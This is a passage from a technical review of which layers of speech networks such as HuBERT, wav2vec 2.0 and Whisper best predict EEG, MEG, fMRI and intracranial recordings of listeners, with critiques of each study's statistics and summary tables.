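All the best-layer scores were significant, but the test was weak. Yang and colleagues built their null distribution by shuffling individual time points. In both speech models and EEG, moments close together in time tend to be similar, and this alone can make the two sets of distances correlate. Shuffling removes the similarity between neighboring moments, so two unrelated signals that vary smoothly could still produce a significant result. Shifting a whole signal in time would have preserved that similarity.

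## Which layers predict EEG best?

The best layer differs between studies, and only some find an advantage for early layers. With the same English-trained HuBERT model, Alickovic and colleagues got their highest score from layer 5 of 12, while Anderson and colleagues got theirs from layer 9. Whisper, which is trained with transcripts, has given its best predictions from its middle or last layers.

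### Early layers in a Danish experiment

Alickovic and colleagues predicted the EEG from the voice the listener was attending to. The English-trained HuBERT model scored 0.051, 0.054 and 0.050 at layers 1, 5 and 12, which corresponds to 0.26%, 0.29% and 0.25% of the variance in the EEG. The scores are almost the same across layers, rising slightly before the middle.

The gap between HuBERT and conventional acoustic features is wider. The best acoustic set, which combined the loudness envelope with its rate of change, scored 0.042. Even HuBERT's last layer scored 0.008 higher than that, and only 0.004 lower than layer 5. The plain envelope scored 0.039, MFCCs 0.037, the spectrogram 0.032 and pitch 0.029. All the acoustic features together scored only 0.038, less than the envelope features alone, probably because the model had to estimate more weights from the same amount of EEG.

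Layers 1 to 5 predicted EEG significantly better than layers 6 to 12 (p < 0.05) in an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain. Alickovic and colleagues do not state what counted as one observation in this test, though in their comparison of HuBERT with acoustic features it was an electrode. They also do not state whether they chose the boundary between the two groups of layers before seeing the scores. The boundary falls directly after the best layer, which makes an advantage for the early layers easier to find.

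A rough calculation suggests that the observations were not the listeners' average scores. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, the scores of different listeners had a standard deviation of about 0.017. Suppose the Danish listeners varied by a similar amount and each of the 17 contributed one score per layer. The ANOVA would then compare 85 scores from the early layers with 119 from the later ones, and the standard error of the difference would be

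$$0.017 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{85} + \tfrac{1}{119}} \approx 0.0024$$

A difference would need to be about 0.005 to be significant, which is more than the gap between layers 5 and 12. The test therefore probably treated electrodes or single trials as observations, or included other models whose results vary more across layers. If it used electrodes, the result provides little evidence about other listeners.

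Alickovic and colleagues also trained a HuBERT model from scratch on about 65 hours of Danish speech, the language of their listeners. Its score fell from 0.035 at layer 1 to 0.015 at layer 12, so the last layer explained less than a fifth as much variance as the first. The early layers had a much larger advantage than in the English model. But both scores are below that of the plain envelope, and the model had only about a fifteenth as much training data as the English one, so its deep layers may not have learned much that is useful.

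The two models have the same architecture and were tested with the same listeners and recordings, so the difference in slope must come from training. The training language and the amount of data both differed, so either could be the cause. A third model started from the English weights, received new final layers and continued training on the Danish speech. Its best layer, like that of the English model, predicted the EEG better than the envelope features did.

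### Middle and late layers in an English experiment

In Anderson and colleagues' main experiment, 19 listeners heard one English audiobook. Of wav2vec 2.0's 12 layers, layer 7 predicted their EEG best, with a score of 0.055. HuBERT's best layer was layer 9. Whisper-small, which has 12 encoder layers, did best at its last layer, with a score of 0.057. The difference between the best layers of Whisper-small and wav2vec 2.0 was not significant.

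These scores are close to those from the Danish experiment. The envelope features also scored about the same in both experiments, with 0.041 in the English one and 0.042 in the Danish one. However, the layer that best predicts EEG differs between the two experiments.

Whisper's score rose fairly steadily with depth, while the scores of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT peaked and then declined. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the last layers of the self-supervised models return to representing the sounds that these models have to predict. They judged the difference in shape from a plot of the scores and did not test whether layers 7 and 9 scored higher than the first and last layers of the same models, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain.

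They did test the trend in Whisper-base, a smaller version with six encoder layers. The rank correlation between depth and score averaged 0.77 and was significantly above zero across the 19 listeners (p = 0.00015). This is stronger evidence about people in general than the Danish ANOVA, because each listener counts once. A rank correlation shows that deeper layers tend to score higher, but not by how much.

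The best layers of two networks can have different numbers and still predict much the same thing. Anderson and colleagues put Whisper-small's layer 12 and wav2vec 2.0's layer 7 into one regression, which scored 0.060. They then used variance partitioning, which splits the explained variance into a part that both sets of features can predict and parts that only one of them can. If $r_W$ and $r_V$ are the scores of the two layers on their own and $r_{WV}$ is their joint score, the shared proportion is

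$$\frac{r_W^2 + r_V^2 - r_{WV}^2}{r_{WV}^2}$$

Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 shared about 75% of the explained variance, while Whisper alone accounted for about 15% and wav2vec 2.0 alone for about 9%. A middle layer of one model and the last layer of the other therefore predicted largely the same part of the EEG, so a layer's number is a poor guide to its content across models.

HuBERT allows a more direct comparison because both teams used the same published model. But the Danish listeners heard a language the model was not trained on, with a second voice in the background. Anderson and colleagues also used a lower frequency band, limited the network almost entirely to past sound, and reduced each layer to 10 components. Any of these differences could have moved the peak from layer 5 to layer 9.

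### Attended and ignored speech

Anderson and colleagues also analysed existing EEG recordings of 27 people who heard two stories at once for 30 minutes, one in each ear. Fifteen people attended to *20,000 Leagues under the Sea* and 12 to *Journey to the Center of the Earth*. The researchers predicted each listener's EEG from the attended story and, separately, from the ignored one.

The researchers expected deep layers to lose their advantage for ignored speech. Earlier experiments had found that the brain's usual response to unexpected words disappears when people ignore a voice, while some of its response to the sound remains.

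For the attended story, Whisper-base's score rose with depth (average rank correlation 0.78), as it had with a single speaker. Adding layer 4, 5 or 6 to the envelope features improved the prediction, with layer 6 raising the score from 0.041 to 0.055. Earlier layers did not help significantly, although all six layers had helped in the single-speaker experiment.

For the ignored story, the score fell with layer depth. The rank correlation between depth and score averaged −0.26, significantly below zero (p = 0.01), and no layer improved on the envelope features.

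The network, listeners, EEG and analysis were the same in both cases, so a fixed property of the layers, such as how quickly their features change, cannot easily explain why the slope reversed. A weaker brain response to the ignored voice could flatten the slope, but would not by itself reverse it. The reversal suggests that the advantage of Whisper's deep layers depends on how the listener processes the speech.

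Alickovic and colleagues also predicted the EEG from the attended voice, so attention does not explain the Danish result. Anderson and colleagues used only Whisper for the two-speaker recordings, so their data do not show whether a second voice moves HuBERT's peak to an earlier layer.

### Identifying the attended voice

Researchers can also use a network's layers to work out which of two voices a person is attending to. Hearing aids might one day use this method, called attention decoding, to amplify the right voice. This task tests layers less directly than a prediction score does, because useful features must both relate to the brain activity and help tell the attended voice from the ignored one.

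*Investigating Self-Supervised Deep Representations for EEG-Based Auditory Attention Decoding* (Thakkar, Hai and Elhilali, 2023) compared features from six self-supervised networks, using EEG from 57 listeners in three public datasets, each in a different language. The networks were HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and three smaller ones (AlBERT, Mockingjay and TERA) that learn to reconstruct hidden parts of a spectrogram.

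They trained linear decoders to reconstruct each voice's features from the EEG. The features were either 20 principal components of a network's last layer or 60 components, 20 each from its first, middle and last layers. One decoder reconstructed the attended voice and was counted as correct when its reconstruction resembled the attended voice at least as closely as the ignored one. A second decoder did the same for the ignored voice. Chance accuracy was 50%.

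| Features | Correct, attended-voice decoder | Correct, ignored-voice decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 69% | 49% |
| Spectrogram | 71% | 51% |
| HuBERT, last layer | 58% | 57% |
| HuBERT, three layers | 60% | 58% |
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | 55% | 59% |
| wav2vec 2.0, three layers | 57% | 60% |
| WavLM, last layer | 52% | 53% |
| WavLM, three layers | 56% | 57% |
| TERA, last layer | 62% | 71% |
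| TERA, three layers | 59% | 69% |

With the attended-voice decoder, no network beat the envelope or the spectrogram on average. Adding the first and middle layers raised the accuracy of HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM by two to four percentage points, but lowered the accuracy of the three smaller networks by three to seven. With the ignored-voice decoder, all the networks did better than the acoustic features. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that the brain may encode ignored speech in a non-linear way that deep features capture. Their result seems to conflict with Anderson and colleagues' finding that Whisper added nothing to the envelope for ignored speech, but the two teams used different networks and measured different things.

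The results behind these averages also differ greatly between datasets. In one dataset, TERA's last layer identified the attended voice in 77% of cases, and the spectrogram did so in 70%. In the English dataset, the envelope was right in 94% of cases and HuBERT's last layer in only 33%. The averages and standard deviations for the English dataset match a single decision for each of its 18 listeners, with 17 correct for the envelope and 6 for HuBERT. Guessing would produce 6 or fewer correct decisions about 12% of the time, so HuBERT's result is compatible with chance. Thakkar and colleagues report no significance tests for the differences between features.

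They did not test a middle layer on its own, so we cannot tell from their results which layer is best. Alickovic and colleagues, who used encoding models instead of decoders, identified the attended voice more often with HuBERT's layer 5 than with acoustic features. The last layer may therefore be a poor choice for this task, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

*Improved Decoding of Attentional Selection in Multi-Talker Environments* (Han, Choudhari and colleagues, 2023) did compare individual layers, but with electrodes inside the skull. Three epilepsy patients listened to one of two simultaneous conversations, with street noise or a babble of voices in the background. The researchers measured the strength of activity between 70 and 150 Hz, far above the range of most EEG studies of speech. The speech model was WavLM Large, which has 24 transformer layers.

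With four seconds of brain activity per decision, accuracy rose with layer depth, fell slightly and then rose again. The 11th layer, counting from the output of the convolutional layers, was best on average. With only half a second per decision, decisions based on WavLM features were correct in 72.9% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the spectrogram and 63.3% for the envelope. With eight seconds, WavLM's advantage over the spectrogram shrank to about one percentage point, at 92.6% compared with 91.5%.

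A WavLM network with random weights did worse than the acoustic features, so the architecture alone does not explain WavLM's advantage. Han and colleagues also reduced WavLM's 1,024 features to 28, the number of frequency bands in their spectrogram. For this test, they used voices that software had separated from the mixture and a version of WavLM without access to future sound. With half a second per decision, WavLM still scored higher (69.0% compared with 64.6%), so its larger number of features does not explain the advantage either.

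They also fitted encoding models with 100 components per layer. The middle layers generally predicted brain activity better than the shallowest and deepest ones, though the spectrogram did better than WavLM at some electrodes.

Some attention-decoding studies don't show which layers predict EEG best. *Auditory Attention Decoding without Spatial Information* (2026), a study of 28 listeners, uses speech features from layer 14 of a large wav2vec 2.0 model, reduced to 64 components. The researchers chose this layer based on an earlier study and did not compare it with others.

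### EEG and MEG studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Aligning Brain Signals with Multimodal Speech and Vision Embeddings*, Shapovalenko and Auster (2025) conclude that middle layers match EEG best, but their results do not support a ranking of layers. They divided EEG recordings of people listening to the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* into short stretches around each word, then tried to predict EEG features from 10 principal components of each wav2vec 2.0 layer. The main analysis used one listener, and a further check used three.

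They measured success partly with $R^2$, the proportion of variance that a model explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_t$ is a measured value, $\hat{y}_t$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the measured values. Unlike a squared correlation, this $R^2$ is negative when the predictions have larger errors than always predicting the average would. On the test data, it was negative for every individual layer. When features from several layers were concatenated, it fell further as the number of layers grew, from −0.03 to −0.34.

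On the training data, $R^2$ was about 0.05 but the correlation was about 0.78. These are inconsistent if they describe the same values, because a correlation of 0.78 would normally go with an $R^2$ of about 0.6. The correlation may have been calculated across EEG features with different average levels, which would make it high even if the model predicted little of the change from word to word. Shapovalenko and Auster acknowledge that their models failed to generalise. A layer profile is informative only if at least some layers predict new data.

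*Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* (Luo, Zhu et al., 2026) found the closest match to EEG near the end of AV-HuBERT, a 12-layer relative of HuBERT that processes video as well as sound. Twenty native English speakers listened to 16 one-minute recordings of speech mixed with equally loud noise from roads and playgrounds. They also watched a video of a road or playground, which either matched the noise or did not.

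Luo and colleagues used representational similarity analysis instead of regression. They compared whole recordings, not moments within a sentence, so each comparison uses only 120 pairs. When the video matched the noise, the similarity between the EEG and the network rose from layer 1 to layer 11 and fell at layer 12.

With a mismatched video, the similarity was significant only at the first layer of the original model, and at no layer of a version further trained to transcribe noisy speech. The researchers attribute this to the further training, which used matching sound and video. But the original model also lost most of its similarity without that training. Both conditions used the same 16 speech recordings, so similarity based mainly on the speech should have remained when the video changed. Much of the similarity may therefore come from the background noise and the video.

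To look at separate aspects of the speech, Luo and colleagues then fitted a TRF with four features: the speech envelope, the noise envelope, the start of each word and each word's surprisal. They used the fitted weights to calculate the response each feature would produce on its own, and compared this simulated response with the network. In the original model, the speech envelope matched the first eight layers best, the noise envelope peaked at layer 6 and word starts peaked at layer 11. Surprisal rose with depth and then levelled off. In the version with further training, the linguistic features overtook the acoustic ones at layer 6 instead of layer 9.

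This pattern is mainly about the network. A simulated response contains only the chosen feature and the fitted weights, so a good match shows that the layer varies with that feature, not that it predicts the recorded EEG well. The measure may also reflect simple differences between the recordings. For example, the simulated response to word starts is a series of identical waves, one per word, so its overall size depends on the number of words. Deep layers could match it partly because they distinguish fast speech from slow speech.

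In Yang and colleagues' comparison of audio language models, the layer with the highest Spearman RSA in the *Alice* data ranged from layer 2 in Ultravox 8B to the final layer in GLM-4-Voice. It was layer 16 in Granite-Speech and layer 30 in Qwen2-Audio.

Additional training can move the best layer almost from one end of a network to the other. The base version of Baichuan-Audio peaked at layer 2, with a score of 0.153, while the version trained further to follow instructions peaked at its final layer, with 0.169. But a peak's position means little when scores are similar across layers, as they were for Audio-Flamingo-3 in the *Alice* data. Its best layer was about layer 21 in that data and layer 27 in the *Old Man and the Sea* data.

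Yang and colleagues found that the models were most similar to EEG 250 to 500 ms after the start of the sentence. They link this to the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 ms after an unexpected word. But the N400 follows individual words, not the start of a sentence, so the timing is weak evidence that the models match the brain's processing of meaning.

The best layer may also differ between listeners. Hamada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Speech Representations in Whisper Align with MEG Responses*, recorded MEG from two Japanese speakers, who each listened to 23 stories of about ten minutes. They reduced each layer of Whisper-small to 50 components, fitted a TRF to 21 stories and tested it on the other two. Layer 12 best predicted one person's brain activity, with an average score of 0.067, and layer 7 best predicted the other's, with an average score of 0.095.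 In both people, every layer except layer 0 predicted brain activity better than the envelope and the spectrogram did.

These scores are not directly comparable with those from EEG. Hamada and colleagues used a different recording method, and they also played each test story twice and averaged the two responses. If the noise is independent between the two recordings, averaging halves its power, which can raise the highest possible correlation by a factor of up to $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.4).

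Two people are too few to show how common such differences are. Their scores peaked in different layers but did not rise steadily across layers, so some of the difference could be noise. If listeners do have different best layers, a group average would smooth out their separate peaks and could look flatter than any individual's profile.

### Studies by model and method

The table covers the studies that compared layers or combinations of layers. Among the regression studies of self-supervised speech models, early layers had an advantage only in the Danish experiment. No two research teams used the same combination of task, language, filter and dimension reduction, so the differences between their best layers have no single obvious cause. Recordings are EEG unless the task column gives another method, and "PCs" stands for principal components.

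| Study | Model | Task | Language | Filter | Dimension reduction | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alickovic and colleagues | HuBERT, English-trained | Attend to one of two speakers | Danish | 1–10 Hz | Not stated | 5 of 12 |
| Alickovic and colleagues | HuBERT, Danish-trained | Attend to one of two speakers | Danish | 1–10 Hz | Not stated | Score falls from layer 1 to layer 12 |
| Anderson and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 | One speaker | English | 0.5–8 Hz | 10 PCs | 7 of 12 |
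| Anderson and colleagues | HuBERT | One speaker | English | 0.5–8 Hz | 10 PCs | 9 of 12 |
| Anderson and colleagues | Whisper-small | One speaker | English | 0.5–8 Hz | 10 PCs | 12 of 12 |
| Anderson and colleagues | Whisper-base | Attend to one of two speakers | English | 0.5–8 Hz | 10 PCs | 6 of 6 for attended speech; score falls with depth for ignored speech |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Six self-supervised networks | Attention decoding | Three languages | 0–8 Hz | 20 PCs per layer | No consistent gain from adding first and middle layers to the last |
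| Han and colleagues | WavLM Large | Attention decoding, electrodes inside the skull | English | 70–150 Hz | None in the main decoding test | 11th, counting the convolutional output as the first |
| Shapovalenko and Auster | wav2vec 2.0 | One speaker | English | Above 2 Hz | 10 PCs | None established; negative test $R^2$ at every layer |
| Luo and colleagues | AV-HuBERT | Speech in noise, with video | English | 1–10 Hz | 205 PCs | 11 of 12 |
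| Yang and colleagues | 12 audio language models | One speaker | English | Not stated | 20 PCs | From layer 2 to the final layer (Spearman RSA, *Alice* data) |
| Hamada and colleagues | Whisper-small | One speaker, MEG | Japanese | 0.1–100 Hz | 50 PCs | 12 of 12 in one listener, 7 of 12 in the other |

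## Which brain areas do different layers predict?

In recordings that separate brain areas, the layer that best predicts a response depends on the area. Relatively shallow layers best predict areas that handle the early processing of sound, and deeper layers best predict areas further along. The best layer is much deeper for the speech areas of the cortex than for the auditory nerve. Within the cortex, it often varies little, and upper-middle layers predict most areas well.

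### From the ear to the language areas

In the inner ear, the cochlea splits sound into its frequencies, and the auditory nerve carries the signal to the brainstem. The signal then passes through several relays, including the inferior colliculus in the midbrain and the medial geniculate body in the thalamus, before it reaches the primary auditory cortex. This area lies on Heschl's gyrus, a fold inside the deep groove above the temporal lobe. The neighbouring superior temporal gyrus (STG), on the outer surface of the brain, responds to speech sounds and their combinations. The inferior frontal gyrus, the angular gyrus and the precuneus are further from the primary auditory cortex and are more involved in processing words and meaning.

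The relays between the ear and the cortex do much of the processing of sound. According to *Neuro-oscillatory models of cortical speech processing* (2025), they extract cues such as a sound's location before the signal reaches the cortex, and animals can tell sounds apart without an auditory cortex. Primary auditory cortex is therefore a fairly late stage of hearing, even though it is the first stage in the cortex, so there is no strong reason to expect it to match a network's very first layers.

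Speech also travels through the brain along parallel routes, so "higher" areas do not always respond later than "lower" ones. *Parallel encoding of speech in human frontal and temporal lobes* describes three frontal areas that respond to speech at the same time as the earliest responses in the STG, or before them. These areas connect to the thalamus and to primary auditory cortex, so they may not depend on the STG for their input.

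### Layer preferences in fMRI

In *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022) mapped which layers best predicted each part of the cortex. Six people listened to more than five hours of stories from *The Moth Radio Hour* in an fMRI scanner. For every layer and every voxel (a small block of brain tissue that the scanner measures as one unit), the researchers fitted an encoding model to 26 stories and tested it on a ten-minute story. They compared HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 with two older self-supervised networks: wav2vec, which has only convolutional layers, and APC, a three-layer recurrent network that predicts upcoming sound.

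Upper-middle layers predicted cortical responses best on average, and the shallowest and deepest layers did worse. HuBERT's layer 9 scored highest of all the layers, as it did among HuBERT's layers in Anderson and colleagues' EEG data. Layer 9 was also the best layer within auditory cortex, so simply ranking the layers by area would show little difference between auditory cortex and the rest of the brain.

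To look for finer differences, Vaidya and colleagues put HuBERT's scores in a table with one row per voxel and one column for each of 13 layers (the convolutional output and the 12 transformer layers). They then removed the average of every row and column. If $C_{vl}$ is the score of layer $l$ in voxel $v$, the adjusted score is

$$\tilde{C}_{vl} = C_{vl} - \bar{C}_{v} - \bar{C}_{l} + \bar{C}$$

where $\bar{C}_v$ is the voxel's average over layers, $\bar{C}_l$ the layer's average over voxels and $\bar{C}$ the average of the whole table. PCA on the adjusted scores then finds the pattern across layers along which voxels differ most. This first component explained 57% of the variance, and no other component explained more than 10%. It contrasted lower layers with upper-middle ones, so a voxel's position on it summarises the voxel's layer preference in one number. Primary auditory cortex fell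 on the side of the lower layers, and the angular gyrus and precuneus on the side of the upper-middle layers.

These preferences are relative. Suppose layers 1 and 9 score 0.20 and 0.21 in an auditory voxel, and 0.05 and 0.12 in a voxel of the angular gyrus. Layer 9 is better in both, by 0.04 on average but by only 0.01 in the auditory voxel. The adjusted scores in the auditory voxel are therefore +0.015 for layer 1 and −0.015 for layer 9, so the map would show a preference for the early layer there.

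The actual results look much like this example. Vaidya and colleagues report that lower layers predicted about as well as upper-middle layers only in primary auditory cortex, and they were not better even there. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) reports the same pattern in eight people who listened to stories from the same programme. In both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, one layer best predicted both the high-level language areas and the primary auditory areas. The early layers nearly matched it in the primary areas but fell clearly behind in the language areas. This difference between the areas grew only after the researchers trained the networks on brain recordings.

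Noise can also affect a relative map. A voxel with almost no signal scores near zero at every layer. Subtracting the layer averages, which are highest in the upper-middle layers, makes this flat profile look like a preference for the other layers. Vaidya and colleagues limited this problem in their brain map by showing only voxels with an average score above 0.15.

Voxels' layer preferences were also related to how well other features predicted their responses. Across the cortex, word meanings tended to better predict voxels that preferred upper-middle layers (a correlation of 0.45). Noise could produce part of this correlation, since noisy voxels have low scores for word meanings and appear to prefer early layers. Within auditory cortex, spectrotemporal features, which describe how the sound's energy changes over time and frequency, better predicted voxels that preferred lower layers (a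 correlation of −0.33 with the preference for upper-middle layers). Noise is less able to explain this second correlation because it would push it in the opposite direction.

Variance partitioning helps explain why layer 9 predicts responses well even in auditory cortex. When Vaidya and colleagues combined layer 9 with spectrotemporal features or with features that describe how speakers form each phoneme, those features explained almost nothing that layer 9 did not. Layer 1 contained much the same information as the spectrotemporal features. It explained responses in early auditory cortex that the phoneme features missed, but the phoneme features did better in the lateral and posterior temporal cortex. Layer 9 thus adds information about speech while keeping most of the acoustic information needed to predict responses in auditory cortex.

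### From the auditory nerve to the superior temporal gyrus

fMRI averages over seconds, and both of these studies reported results only for the cortex. Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, extended the comparison in both respects. They recorded from 553 electrodes on the auditory cortex of nine neurosurgical patients who listened to English sentences, 81 of them on Heschl's gyrus and 472 on the STG. They measured activity between 70 and 150 Hz, which reflects the firing of neurons near the electrode.

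Li and colleagues simulated the earlier stages because no one can routinely record from the auditory nerve or midbrain of a healthy listener. They ran the same sentences through established biophysical models of 50 nerve fibres and 100 neurons in the inferior colliculus.

They predicted each site's activity from every layer of HuBERT and divided the explained variance by that of a conventional model with 208 acoustic and phonetic features:

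$$\text{relative score} = \frac{R^2_{\text{layer}}}{R^2_{\text{conventional}}}$$

A relative score of 1 means the layer predicts as well as the conventional features. The table gives the best transformer layer for each stage and includes only the electrodes used in the layer comparison.

| Stage | Data | Best transformer layer | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve | 50 simulated fibres | 1 | 1.40 |
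| Inferior colliculus | 100 simulated neurons | 1 | 1.76 |
| Heschl's gyrus | 53 electrodes | 1, with all layers about equal | 1.03 (not significantly above 1) |
| STG | 144 electrodes | 10 | 1.23 |

The contrast between the simulated stages and the STG is the clearest example of layers lining up with the auditory system. HuBERT's convolutional layers and first four transformer layers predicted the nerve and midbrain best. Among the convolutional layers, the earlier ones were better for the nerve and the later ones were better for the midbrain. Li and colleagues found the same trend in other networks with a similar architecture.

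The match between the early layers and the auditory nerve and midbrain is less surprising because those responses were simulated. The biophysical models apply filters and then non-linear steps to short stretches of sound, as convolutional layers do. The match shows that the early layers resemble what physiologists believe the nerve and midbrain do, which is weaker evidence than a match with actual recordings.

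Heschl's gyrus only partly fits the sequence. All transformer layers predicted its responses about equally well, and none did significantly better than the conventional features. But its timing was intermediate. Li and colleagues estimated from spectrogram TRFs that responses to a sound last less than 100 ms in the nerve and midbrain, about 200 ms in Heschl's gyrus and 300 ms or more at some STG electrodes. They suggest that the STG may not depend on primary auditory cortex alone, since it also receives input directly from the thalamus. The small sample is another possible reason for the mismatch, because only four of the nine patients had electrodes on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, where Heschl's gyrus lies.

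The statistical tests treated electrodes as the observations, so they do not show how much the pattern varies between people. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the results were largely consistent across patients.

Responses also vary within the STG. Li and colleagues sorted its 144 speech-responsive electrodes into two groups by the shape of their average response to a sentence. At 83 electrodes, activity continued throughout the sentence. Layer 10 predicted this sustained group best, with a relative score of 1.26, and layers 6 to 12 did not differ significantly. The other 61 electrodes responded mainly to the start of the sentence. Layer 5 predicted this group best, with a relative score of 1.20, but it was significantly better only than layer 1. Information about when a sentence begins thus seems to remain available in most layers, while information that predicts the sustained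 response increases with depth.

These two types of response occur in the same gyrus. Electrodes 4 mm apart can separate them, but scalp EEG would mix them.

Li and colleagues also looked at why deep layers predict the STG well. In deeper layers of HuBERT, self-attention gave more weight to the preceding phonemes and syllables, which did not happen in a network with random weights. The layers that did this most also predicted the STG best, but this relation did not hold for the auditory nerve, midbrain or Heschl's gyrus. However, the correlation is based on 12 layers, and any two quantities that rise with depth will be correlated across them.

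### Does every network show the ordering?

In a larger comparison of 19 networks, Tuckute and colleagues tested whether the ordering is common to networks in general. They took nine of the networks from engineering projects and trained the other ten to recognise words, speakers, everyday sounds or musical genres. They used two fMRI datasets, with 8 and 20 listeners, who heard 165 two-second natural sounds. The sounds included speech, music, animals and machines, so the study is more about hearing in general than about language.

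Tuckute and colleagues compared the networks with a set of spectrotemporal filters designed to imitate auditory cortex. All ten of their own networks predicted brain responses better than these filters, but only five of the nine engineering networks did. The other four did worse, some by a wide margin. The engineering networks were built for different tasks, such as removing noise from speech, separating speakers and captioning sounds. They also differed in architecture and training data, so the team could not say why some did worse than the filters. The version of wav2vec 2.0 in this comparison had been further trained on transcripts. Like the other two speech recognisers, it predicted brain responses less well than the team's main networks.

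The researchers tested the ordering only in the 15 networks that beat the filters. For each voxel, they found the stage of the network that predicted it best and expressed its depth as a number from 0 (the first stage) to 1 (the last). They took the median depth in primary auditory cortex and in three surrounding regions (anterior, lateral and posterior). The best stage was deeper in all three than in primary auditory cortex, in both datasets (p < 0.005 for each of the six comparisons). Nearly every network showed this difference. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the weights within each stage, so it depends on what the networks learned and not just on their architecture.

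Ten of the 15 networks are versions of only two architectures, so the networks are not fully independent. The p-values therefore probably overstate the evidence for networks of other kinds. Still, the result agrees with earlier work on self-supervised speech models, including an fMRI study by Millet and colleagues (2022).

The networks separated primary from non-primary cortex but revealed no finer ordering, since the three surrounding regions did not differ significantly from one another. Middle stages, rather than the earliest ones, best predicted primary auditory cortex.

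The exact position of the best stage depended heavily on the method. When Tuckute and colleagues used representational similarity analysis instead of regression, the non-primary regions again matched deeper stages. But the best stages from the two methods shared only 21% of their variance. Random error cannot explain the disagreement, because each method gave almost the same best stages in both datasets (87% shared variance for regression and 94% for representational similarity analysis).

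### Whisper and the timing of brain responses

Recent studies with electrodes on or inside the brain have mostly used Whisper, which has an encoder for sound and a decoder for text. In *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space*, Goldstein, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded four epilepsy patients during about 100 hours of conversation with family, friends and hospital staff. The patients listened for about half of that time and spoke for the rest.

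For each word, Goldstein and colleagues extracted features from three places in a Whisper model with four encoder layers: the encoder's input (layer 0), its top layer and a late layer of the decoder, which received the transcript of the conversation. They reduced each set of features to 50 components and used these to predict activity at 644 electrodes in the left hemisphere. While the patients were listening, the top encoder layer predicted activity significantly at 186 electrodes, the decoder at 135 and layer 0 at 46.

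The encoder's top layer predicted responses better in the STG and in the areas that control and sense speech movements, while the decoder did better in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. This separation between speech and language areas is clearer than studies of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT usually find. However, the decoder is a separate network that works on words, so its advantage in language areas does not show that deeper layers of a speech encoder would have the same advantage. The comparison also covers only layer 0, the top encoder layer and the decoder, which is too few points to show how prediction changes across layers. Layer 0 differs from the top encoder layer in context as well as depth, because the transformer layers can use up to 30 seconds of sound and the layer 0 features cover only 200 ms.

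The division was also incomplete, since either set of features could predict a substantial part of the response at many electrodes. Even in the inferior frontal gyrus, the decoder predicted activity better with both audio and text than with text alone.

Goldstein and colleagues repeated the predictions at 161 time lags, from two seconds before the start of each word to two seconds after it. During listening, encoder-based predictions in the STG peaked on average 54 ms after word onset, and decoder-based predictions in the inferior frontal gyrus peaked at 247 ms. The order reversed when the patients spoke, with predictions peaking about 505 ms before word onset in the inferior frontal gyrus and about 200 ms before it in movement-related areas.

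These times are not the delays of the brain responses themselves, because the encoder features cover the first 200 ms of a word and the brain activity at each lag is an average over a 200 ms window. At 54 ms, the patient has not yet heard most of the sound that the features describe. The comparison also uses sound-based features for one area and word-based features for the other. Because a listener needs time to recognise a word, this difference may explain some of the gap between 54 and 247 ms.

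Ciferri and colleagues (2026) tested how well each of the six encoder layers of a Whisper model predicted ECoG recordings from nine people who listened to a 30-minute podcast, with 1,330 electrodes in total. Layer 4 predicted best. With each listener's average as one observation, it was significantly better than layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, but not layer 5.

In Anderson and colleagues' EEG data, scores for the same size of Whisper model rose with depth all the way to layer 6. The amount of context may explain part of the difference. Ciferri and colleagues gave Whisper clips of only 2.2 seconds, and longer context improved the last layer's predictions in Anderson and colleagues' data. The ECoG study also measured much faster brain activity (70 to 200 Hz) and used a recurrent network instead of linear regression.

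The layer that best predicted brain responses also changed over time, from early layers before and around the start of a word to middle layers afterwards. Over the same period, the best-predicted area shifted from the posterior auditory cortex towards the front of the temporal lobe and the frontal lobe. Predictions from all layers peaked shortly before word onset, but this peak disappeared when Ciferri and colleagues removed the 200 ms of sound before each word from Whisper's input. The simplest explanation is that the peak came from the brain's response to that earlier sound, rather than from listeners anticipating the word, and that early layers predicted best at this point because the brain was still processing the acoustics of the end of the previous word.

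Kazemian, Parvizi and colleagues (2025), in *Intracranial EEG reveals multiplexed encoding of auditory, speech, and language embeddings*, recorded from 344 contacts inside the brains of five people who heard 30 minutes of audiobook excerpts. They played each excerpt twice to estimate a noise ceiling for each moment around word onset. Before a word began, the text model Llama-3 came closer to this ceiling than the older GPT-2 did. Kazemian and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama-3 better captures how context helps listeners predict the next word. But a language model's features for a word also contain information about earlier words, which the brain is still responding to. Separating the two explanations would require a test like Ciferri and colleagues' removal of the earlier sound.

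The time course of Whisper's encoder fell between those of auditory and language models, and its decoder's was closer to that of language models. Kazemian and colleagues then combined Llama-3 with a network that Tuckute and colleagues had trained to recognise words from sound. Each model explained a different part of the activity, often at the same sites in the temporal lobe. So even electrodes inside the brain can record a mixture of auditory and language responses, which limits how precisely any map can assign layers to areas.

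### How sharp is the ordering?

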